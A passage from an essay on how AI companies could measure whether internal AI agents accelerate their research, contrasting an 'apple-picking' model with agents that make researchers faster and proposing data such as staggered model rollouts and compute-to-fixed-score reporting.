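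Frequent releases make the problem worse. In a hypothetical laboratory, researchers find ten improvements a month, and a new agent arrives with ten more within its reach. In one version, the agent finds 80% of its remaining improvements each month. In the other, it finds none itself but makes the researchers about a third faster.

| Month after the new agent arrives | Agent finds improvements and then runs out | Agent makes people faster |
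|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 11.6 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 10.3 | 13.3 |
| Total | 39.9 | 39.9 |

Someone who saw only quarterly totals could not tell these cases apart. If a similar new agent arrived every month, even monthly totals would stay at about 20 in the first case. Published benchmark scores are even less informative, because they come months after the research and also reflect larger training runs.

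Independent tests of public models can't fill the gap, because the agents that speed up a laboratory's research are often unreleased. Kinniment and colleagues, for example, limited their November update to public models.

### What companies could publish

A company could tell the two cases in the table apart by recording when its researchers got each internal model and how many improvements they adopted each week afterwards. The apple-picking model predicts a burst of improvements after each new agent, followed by a decline towards the old rate. If AI mainly makes people faster, the rate should stay up for as long as they use it. The company would need to weigh each improvement by how much it helped, since ten small adjustments may matter less than one new training method.

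It would also help if research teams recorded whether a person proposed each improvement, an agent did, or an agent found it after a person suggested the direction. If agents mostly found improvements by themselves and people's contributions stayed constant, the simple model would fit well. If people's own contributions rose, the model's assumption of a fixed human rate would be wrong. A rise after an agent had found the easy ideas might also mean that people had stopped searching for easy ideas.

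In a stronger test, the company would give a new AI model to a randomly chosen half of its teams at once and to the rest six weeks later. Both groups would have the same computing power and could keep using the previous AI model. The early group should pull ahead at first whether or not the apple-picking model is correct. If it is correct, the later group would mostly catch up once it had the new AI model, because both groups would then have found the same kinds of improvement. If the new AI model instead made people faster, the early group would keep its lead.

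OpenAI came close to running such an experiment by accident when it restricted Astra, because many researchers lost access to a new model at short notice. The restrictions aren't a clean test because most of the Astra experiments that OpenAI ran in late July and early August tested the new security measures. But data on what researchers achieved before, during and after the restrictions would still be useful, particularly for teams whose other work hardly changed.

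Companies could control for computing power by reporting how much they need to train a model to a fixed score. If that amount fell faster after agents became common, better methods would have to be causing at least part of the acceleration, because the score would be the same. Companies could also keep an old agent, without updating it, on one part of the training program while better agents worked on another. METR's model of public contests could then apply inside a company, with people working on the same part from the same starting point.

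Anthropic redacted the evidence because it could help competitors, and a list of its best training methods certainly would. Much of the evidence that would test the apple-picking model is less sensitive. A company could publish how many weeks it takes for an agent's contribution to fall by half, or the ratio of improvements found by people before and after a new model arrived, without revealing what the improvements were.
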